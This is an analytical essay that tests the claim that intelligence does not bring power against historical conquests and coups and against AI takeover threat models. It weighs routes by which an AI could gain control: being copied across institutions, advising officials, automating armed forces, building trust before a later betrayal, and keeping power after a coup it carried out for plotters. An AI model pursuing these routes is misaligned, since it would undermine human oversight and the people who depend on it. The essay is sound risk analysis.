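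Historians disagree about how large the technological lead was. A military historian quoted in the comments on the AI Impacts post puts Native American military technology thousands of years behind, and thinks a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the ocean. Kokotajlo says that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Sharman goes further in *Myths of military revolution*, arguing that new European ways of fighting had little to do with expansion before the Industrial Revolution. He says Europeans succeeded by finding local allies and deferring to powerful states. He mostly writes about gunpowder tactics and the large armies that used them in Europe, so he could be right even if horses, steel and ships mattered a great deal in Mexico.

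This work is fairly consistent with Kokotajlo's account of takeover as diplomacy, but it contradicts the claim that 500 men with a slight lead beat an empire. Most of the soldiers came from Mexico, the conquerors were supplied by sea, and in several respects their lead wasn't slight.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo anticipates the charge that he cherry-picked his examples. He argues that three conquests of this size, by people from one small region within a few decades, can't be a coincidence. He had thought of Cortés and Pizarro first, predicted that there would be similar stories from the same time, and found Albuquerque the same morning. But a search for successful conquerors leaves out the failures, which are needed to estimate how often a small force wins.

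In answer to a question after his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He said the Americas had no other empires as large as the Aztec and Inca ones, so these parties had nothing comparable to conquer.

Several of the failures are informative because they involve the same men. Pánfilo de Narváez, the captain whom the governor had sent to arrest Cortés, later led about 300 men into Florida, and four of them survived. Hernando de Soto had been with Pizarro when he captured Atahualpa. In 1539 he took about 600 men and more than 200 horses to Florida, a much larger force than Pizarro's, and spent three years fighting his way across what is now the southern United States. He made no lasting conquests and died during the expedition, which about half his men survived.

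De Soto had the experience, the horses and the example of Peru, so he should have done well if Kokotajlo's explanation were complete. But he had no emperor to capture who would give him control of millions of people. The Maya, with their many small states, were also much harder to conquer than the Aztecs, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697. A small force apparently does best against a large, centralised state with many resentful subjects, because it can find allies among them and take over the state's government.

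Other failures had less to do with the defenders. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's chief captains, set out in 1534 to take the northern part of the Inca empire. As Dyck recounts, he lost many people in the snow of the Andes and then found that another Spaniard had already claimed the area.

Experience could also help the other side. The New York Review of Books describes Paquiquineo, a Native American who had lived among the Spaniards and converted to Catholicism. In 1570 he went to Virginia as the translator for a Jesuit mission. He waited until the ships had left, then led a rebellion that killed all but one of the Europeans. Philip II of Spain responded by cancelling further exploration of that coast. Paquiquineo already understood that Spaniards without ships were few and far from home, which Townsend thinks Moctezuma's people had to learn during the war.

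These stories don't give a success rate, because they cover only the expeditions that left good records. But they suggest that the conquests depended on meeting the right kind of opponent, and that a small, well-equipped group couldn't generally expect to repeat them.

### The Bolsheviks in 1917

A small group can also take over a state from inside. In February 1917, when the Russian tsar fell, the Bolshevik party had about 2,000 members in the capital, Petrograd. Eight months later it ruled the city and claimed to rule the country. The usual explanation is that Lenin was a brilliant strategist whose small, disciplined party obeyed him.

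In *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* (1976), the historian Alexander Rabinowitch argues instead that the party succeeded largely because it was open, fairly democratic and responsive to what workers and soldiers wanted. It had about 32,000 members in Petrograd by the end of June 1917. In September Lenin, who was in hiding, sent letters demanding an immediate uprising, but the other leaders ignored him and voted to keep only one copy of the letters. They waited, won over the garrison, and then acted through the Petrograd Soviet, an elected council that many soldiers already obeyed. This let them present the seizure of power as a defence of the council against the government.

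Lenin was clever, and without his pressure the party might not have acted. But if his colleagues had obeyed him in September, they might well have failed. The Bolsheviks had an unusually weak opponent, because the government had lost control of its soldiers and wanted to continue a war they hated. In national elections a few weeks after the party took power, it won only about a quarter of the vote. It kept power by dissolving the new assembly and winning a civil war.

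As in Mexico, a small organisation gained control by getting people to join it for their own reasons, and most of them didn't foresee what it would do once it won.

### Strategic advantage without greater intelligence

Nothing suggests that the conquistadors were much more intelligent than the people they conquered. Pizarro couldn't read. Rinke, according to Dyck, sees Cortés as charismatic and good at organising, but otherwise typical of the minor Spanish nobles who went to the Americas to get rich. Townsend insists that a people's technology needn't reflect its intelligence. Following the biologist Jared Diamond, Townsend traces Spain's technological lead to the plants that grew in the Middle East thousands of years earlier, which allowed people in Eurasia to become full-time farmers much sooner than people in the Americas.

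Moctezuma wasn't a fool either. He had the coast watched after the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517, and once Cortés landed, messengers reported to him constantly. Townsend thinks he let the Spaniards into his city because he knew that they would win an open battle or at least kill a great many of his men, and that his subjects would then revolt. Kirkus Reviews, summarising Restall, also calls him a canny strategist who thought he could use the Spaniards.

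He lacked information that he could not have worked out through cleverness alone. By July 1520, a year before Tenochtitlan fell, the German artist Albrecht Dürer was admiring Aztec treasures at an exhibition in Brussels, while the Aztecs still hardly knew what to call the Spaniards.

The conquerors had a strategic advantage, meaning a lead in weapons, knowledge, planning or alliances that lets a smaller party defeat a larger one. Such a lead is different from greater intelligence. The conquests partly support the objection, since they gave enormous power to people of no remarkable intellect. But they also make it less comforting, because if ordinary men could take over an empire with better ships and some useful experience, an AI might not need to be a genius to do something similar.

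These cases are evidence of a danger from intelligence only if intelligence can produce a strategic advantage. Kokotajlo makes this assumption openly, writing that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but "perhaps an intelligence advantage would give it the same benefits as an experience advantage." The history can't confirm this, because none of the conquerors got their advantage from intelligence.

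The step seems fairly safe for technology. An AI that is better than people at research could develop better weapons or software. Kokotajlo suggests that superior software for drones, missile defence, hacking and propaganda might be enough, without new physical inventions. He also imagines a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that end up as the real rulers.

Experience is harder to replace with thought. The Spaniards had learned much of what they knew from decades of violence in the Caribbean, although de Soto had plenty of experience and still failed. An AI could read about every coup and conquest on record, but so can the people guarding against it. The Aztecs had never heard of Cortés before he arrived, whereas people have been writing about hostile AI for decades. But an AI trained on human writing would know far more about us than Cortés knew about Mexico,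 and we might know much less about its goals.

### The scientists who built the bomb

The best historical example for the objection is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. It brought together some of the most academically able people who have ever lived, and they produced a greater strategic advantage than Cortés had, but it belonged to the American government rather than to them.

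Grace's comparison between one clever mind and a hundred thousand workers was about the Manhattan Project. Writing for AI Impacts, Grace adds that von Neumann's joining the project "did not reduce it to an afternoon". He made important contributions to the design of the plutonium bomb, but other people still had to make the plutonium. Grace thinks a few individuals may have saved the project from taking twice as much work, though the most likely candidates were people who managed it.

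The scientists had their greatest influence at the start. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard helped write a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and Einstein signed it. Roosevelt set up a committee, which eventually led to the Manhattan Project. The army considered Einstein a security risk and kept him out of the project.

By 1945 Germany was beaten, and some of the scientists wanted a say in how the government used the bomb. In June a group in Chicago led by James Franck, a Nobel laureate, proposed demonstrating it in an uninhabited place before dropping it on a city. The government asked four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, about a demonstration. They saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use, and added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political and military problems the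 bomb created. In July Szilard organized a petition to President Truman with 70 signatures. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, delayed it, and Truman apparently never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

The scientists did better after the war, when they could speak publicly. They lobbied against a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress gave control to a civilian commission. But they had won by persuading politicians, who still made the decisions. In 1949 a committee of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the work to go ahead, and in 1954 the government took away Oppenheimer's security clearance. Von Neumann, who favoured the hydrogen bomb, remained an influential adviser. Scientists seem to have had the most influence when powerful people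 already wanted what they recommended.

This is strong evidence that being able to invent a weapon doesn't bring control over it. Groves had the guards, the factories and the budget, and the president behind him had the legal authority to decide. It is weaker evidence about what the scientists could have done if they had wanted power for themselves, because they disagreed with one another, most of them trusted the government at least until the war was nearly over, and none of them tried to keep a bomb.

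Two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, Klaus Fuchs and the 19-year-old Theodore Hall, did act on their own, secretly giving the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb. The Soviets tested a close copy in 1949, probably a year or more earlier than they otherwise could have. Fuchs and Hall plausibly did more to change the balance of power than everyone who signed Szilard's petition, although neither gained any power by it.

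An AI that designed weapons for a government would begin in much the same position as the physicists. It could give advice, which officials could ignore, or leak what it knew. But the physicists needed soldiers and factory workers to turn their designs into bombs, and those people took orders from Groves. If copies of the same AI also ran the factories and guarded the weapons, the government would lose the main thing that kept the physicists from controlling the bomb.

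## What power needs besides ability, and which accounts of AI danger survive

Groves could overrule the physicists because soldiers and officials obeyed him on account of his position. The objection assumes that most power likewise comes from being trusted or given authority by others, and that people need not be exceptionally clever to get it.

Patel's example is Donald Trump, whose power comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Much of that power belongs to the office. When a president's term ends at noon on 20 January, the outgoing president loses command of the armed forces but is as intelligent as before.

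This doesn't explain how anyone gets the office. Winning a presidential election takes broad ability, but even the most persuasive person would need voters, a party and a place on the ballot.

Patel suspects that games such as Go and Diplomacy have given people the wrong idea of power, because their designers meant them to reward strategic reasoning. Go is a good example, since a player can place stones without anyone's cooperation. Diplomacy, a board game about alliances between European powers, is a weaker one because its players win largely by getting rivals to trust them. Even so, everyone at the table has agreed to let the players compete, which nobody has done for an AI.

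### What an AI would have to do without

Grace notes that AI systems may lack legal rights and ownership of what they produce, as well as money, allies and a good reputation. Ownership could matter most. When an AI does valuable work, its owner sells the work and keeps the money, and presumably doesn't need to pay the AI to motivate it. An AI could therefore do more for science than any human genius without gaining any power. Grace allows for a small exception, in which an AI that writes advertisements slips in something that also serves its own goals.

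The lack of trust is a separate handicap. An employer who can't tell what an AI system values has a reason to prefer a person, even if the AI is in fact harmless. Suppose that using the AI saves an amount g, and that the employer sees a probability p of a failure that would cost L. Using the AI pays only if

g > p × L

If an AI saves £5,000 a year and a serious failure would cost £1 million, the employer should refuse to use it unless the chance of failure is below one in 200 a year. The risk matters most when the AI is only slightly better than a person with good software, which is the case Grace has in mind. It matters less as the AI's advantage grows or as the AI builds up a good record, though a system that planned to betray its owner later could build one too. It also matters less if others bear most of the loss, since an employer who would pay only a tenth of the damage could accept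 a risk of up to one in 20 a year.

Having no rights can even help AI spread. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that employers of people have to deal with minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, whereas AI comes with few such costs. This makes AI more attractive to use, although the AI itself receives no money.

Grace doesn't assume that the handicaps will last. In one imagined future, AI systems can't vote or own property, and people are suspicious of them, but they are very persuasive and nobody can stop them talking. This creates a constant risk that people will willingly give them power, moved by claims that they are an oppressed minority. The main safeguard is that people know what the systems really want, but it is a weak one given how well AI already does against expert persuaders, at least when the stakes are low.

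### The comparison with corporations

Grace also rewrites the argument for existential risk with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals, profit is not the same as human welfare, and a large company can do things that no individual could. If the argument were sound as it stands, corporations should be on course to take control of the future. They do cause problems, but people and governments mostly keep them under control. So the argument about AI needs a premise about how AI differs from corporations.

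Grace suggests three possible differences: corporations consist of people, who can restrain them to some extent; corporations may not be smart enough to take over; and they may not be coherent enough. The first seems the most important, because a company's staff can resign, strike or talk to a journalist, and their families must live with what the company does.

The East India Company shows how much power a corporation can gain. It began in 1600 as an English trading company and ended up ruling much of India with its own army. But most of its soldiers were Indian, and in 1857 many of them rebelled. The British government took over the company's territories the following year, so Indians still did not govern themselves. The company lost its power partly because it depended on people who could turn against it.

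The comparison is therefore reassuring about AI systems only as long as they also depend on people. A company whose guards, accountants and managers were all copies of one AI would not depend on people in this way, though it might have other weaknesses.

### Other people as an obstacle

Even people with enormous authority have trouble getting others to do what they want, as Adam Elkus points out in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (2023), an essay in The New Atlantis. The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the obstacles that make a plan hard to carry out, and Elkus thinks other people are the greatest source of it. Elkus complains that in stories of AI takeover, only the humans encounter friction.

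The main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it largely in secret with a small group of loyal men. He relied on spies and informants to tell him who would fight and who would collaborate, and everyone in the chain had reason to tell him what he wanted to hear. Being smarter would not have helped him much, because he had no independent way to find out that his information was wrong.

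People also cheat systems that try to manage them. Uber and Lyft drivers have worked together to trigger higher fares. Many clicks and users on the internet are fake, so an AI studying human behaviour online would partly be studying other software.

Elkus admits that none of this decisively refutes the takeover scenarios. Putin's mistakes did not cost him power in Russia, and his plan did enormous harm even though it failed, because he had the authority to order it. The drivers outwitted a pricing system, which is much easier to outwit than an AI that could work out what they were doing. Friction also comes largely from the people who pass on information and carry out orders, so it is a good reason to doubt any plan that needs hundreds of human accomplices, but a weaker reason if machines can do most of the work.

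### Three ways around the need for authority

If people gave an AI authority because it was useful, it would not have to win that authority as a politician does. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to companies that let AI make more of the decisions. States face similar pressure from rival states. Unlike a brilliant physicist, an AI can also be copied and put to work in every bank and ministry. One of Patel's readers argued that ability and power may go together more closely in AI than in people, because the institutions that make AI smarter also use it throughout the economy and government.

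An AI could also act through people who already have authority. Politicians might still formally make the decisions but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Einstein's signature helped get Roosevelt's attention, but Roosevelt had plenty of other advisers. If most officials asked the same few models, those models would have far more influence than any human adviser. But that influence would give an AI power only if its advice served some aim of its own.

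Force can sometimes replace consent. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse to obey, as the tsar's soldiers in Petrograd did in 1917. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automating the police and the army would weaken this check on governments. Machines could then impose decisions that most people opposed. But people control the weapons now. An AI would first have to get that control, probably in one of the other two ways, or build something more powerful without being stopped.

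### Whether control stays with people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of AI forecasting, expect people to keep control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that its effects depend on power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence. In their view, technology has mainly increased the power of the people who use it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their claim that separating capability from power rebuts the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI.

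They also expect the change to take decades, because somebody has to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to reorganise around it. Productivity statistics barely reflected electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Mistakes slow adoption further. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

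*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated the argument in September 2025. It says that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external" to the systems, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. This is close to the theory behind the objection, because a system still needs a customer, a licence or somebody's permission, however clever it is.

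The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the boldest users, not the most cautious, will determine how fast AI spreads. While hospitals were careful about sepsis tools, their doctors started asking ChatGPT. The group cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armies. It expects AI companies to use AI to build superintelligence, which could then influence officials to remove other obstacles.

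The group also mocks the idea that intelligence is too vague to compare. It argues that size is vague too, since a long thin snake is bigger than a person in one way and smaller in another, but a jumbo jet is clearly bigger than both. This is a fair answer to one of Narayanan and Kapoor's points, but it doesn't answer their claim that power matters more than intelligence. Something can far exceed a person in one respect and still be under that person's control, as a jumbo jet is under its pilot's.

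The argument about boldness is better. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits "should be" external, which is partly a recommendation rather than a prediction. People who choose to keep a limit can later drop it, and a company losing to its competitors has a reason to. But the AI Futures Project's claim that superintelligence could talk officials out of the remaining limits assumes much of what the objection disputes.

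### How much people already delegate

Both sides use figures on how widely people have adopted AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The AI Futures Project cites much higher figures for particular groups, all published by the summer of 2025:

- 51% of government employees in one survey used AI daily or several times a week.
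- 76% of doctors in one study used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions.
- The share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.
- Microsoft's chief executive said that AI wrote 30% of the company's code.

These figures are compatible, since many people can each use AI for a few minutes a week. The first set is more than two years old, and AI has since become far better at paid work, so both sets probably understate current use.

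But they measure use, and the theory of power is about delegation. A survey would count a doctor who asks an AI to check a treatment plan for dangers as a user, along with one who follows whatever the AI recommends, but only the second has handed over the decision. Programmers at Microsoft come closer to delegating if they accept the AI's code without reading it, though the figure doesn't show how often they do.

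The AI Futures Project also cites the American tariffs of April 2025. Several news outlets reported that the rates matched what four popular chatbots recommended when asked how to calculate them. The government denied that AI had set the rates. If a staff member did get the formula from a chatbot, AI had a large effect on world trade for a while. But the president still decided to impose the tariffs, and nothing suggests that the chatbot was trying to bring them about.

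Kulveit and colleagues propose better measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. These measures would need good records of who approved what, because without them it would be hard to tell whether a person made a decision or just let it through. One of Patel's readers claimed in 2026 that companies had put $25 billion into securing AI agents while neglecting ways to prove that a particular person had approved a particular action. The figure came with a link to a newsletter and deserves little weight.

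The figures are good evidence that people quickly adopt AI when it is useful to them, even when their employers are cautious, but weak evidence about how much control anyone has given up.

### What each threat model needs from intelligence

The objection affects threat models very differently depending on how the AI is supposed to get power. There are four main kinds. In the first, a single system outwits everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the second, which Patel expects, automated firms outcompete people. The third is a coup, and Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a few people could use AI to seize power. The fourth, described by Kulveit and colleagues, is a gradual handover that nobody plans.

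| Threat model | What AI must be good at | What else must happen | Most relevant step of the objection | Force of the objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system outwits everyone | Strategy, persuasion and technology, far beyond any person | The system gets money, access and helpers, or finds a way to do without them | Premise 4: what holds among people also holds for AI | Strong against a slightly superhuman system, much weaker against a vastly superhuman one |
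| Automated firms outcompete people | Ordinary paid work, done cheaply and in bulk | Owners let the firms run themselves | Step 3: intelligence is not a main source of power among people | Weak |
| A few people seize power using AI | The work of the staff whose support they would otherwise need | Ambitious people control the AI | Premise 1: the most intelligent people do not hold the most power | Very weak, and partly supports the threat model |
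| People gradually hand over control | The same ordinary work, including routine decisions | Competition continues and resistance fails | Step 5: greater intelligence would not by itself give AI power | Very weak, since people give the power away |

Yudkowsky and Soares make the boldest claim in their book. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises it as saying that AI companies are trying to build systems smarter than people at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. Soares agreed in an interview with Clearer Thinking that AIs that did not care about people and used the world's resources for their own ends would tend to kill everyone as a side effect. Premise 1 is not a problem for this account, because *Isn't intelligence overrated?* makes clear that they mean broad ability, including charm. The dispute is over premise 4. A system only slightly better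 than the best people would start without money, allies or legal rights, and would face all the friction that Elkus describes. The objection is strong against such a system. Most of those handicaps would stop mattering if the system could invent technology that let it do without human help, but we can't learn from evidence about people whether it could.

Patel's automated firms need much less from intelligence. Suppose that they start with 1% of an economy and grow by 10% a year, while everyone else grows by 5%. After t years, their size relative to everyone else's is

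(1/99) × (1.10/1.05)^t

and they reach half the economy after about 99 years. If they grow by 50% a year, it takes about 13. Nobody has to be outwitted at any point, and step 3 of the objection does little to stop it, because a company can outgrow its rivals without any one mind in it being brilliant. The evidence about groups even makes this threat model more plausible.

Ownership matters more here than intelligence. If people own the firms and can replace the AI that runs them, the firms' growth makes shareholders rich and leaves the AI with nothing. That could be very bad for everyone who owns no shares, but it would become an AI takeover only if the owners lost control or stopped exercising it.

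In Davidson and colleagues' threat model, people supply the ambition and much of the authority. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many of them may refuse. A leader who could replace them with AI systems loyal only to that leader would no longer need their cooperation. This is more worrying if, as the objection's evidence suggests, powerful people are mostly ambitious and only moderately bright, because AI could supply the ability they lack.

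A commenter on LessWrong added that such a plot would also make an AI takeover easier. The plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power, and they could not easily use other people to control it. If the AI had its own aims, it could seize power for the plotters and then keep it. It would not need to persuade the public, because the plotters would already have put it in position.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power without any person or AI plotting to take it. In their view, economies and states serve people reasonably well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they need people's work. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and governments rely on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. If AI did most of this work, people would lose their bargaining power even if every AI system did exactly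 what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

Using the state to fix the problem could make it worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

The objection has little force against this account, because here people give the power away. Its doubtful claim is that states look after people mainly because they need them. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably in part because it already was one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many countries take great care not to upset them. But Norway still needs its citizens to run the country, and pensioners vote alongside millions of workers, so we can't tell from either case what would happen if the state needed hardly anyone.

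In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) also objects that society in this account slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas people interpret what is happening to them and organise. Jedlička thinks that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the slide, such as a political movement against AI. The expectation of very advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

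This is a good criticism, though Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance. They expect companies made rich by AI to lobby against restrictions, and people and countries that hold out against AI to lose ground to those that adopt it. They also include a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is roughly right, many workers would be doing well during the years when they could still threaten to strike, and the movement Jedlička expects might gain strength only after their labour had lost most of its value.
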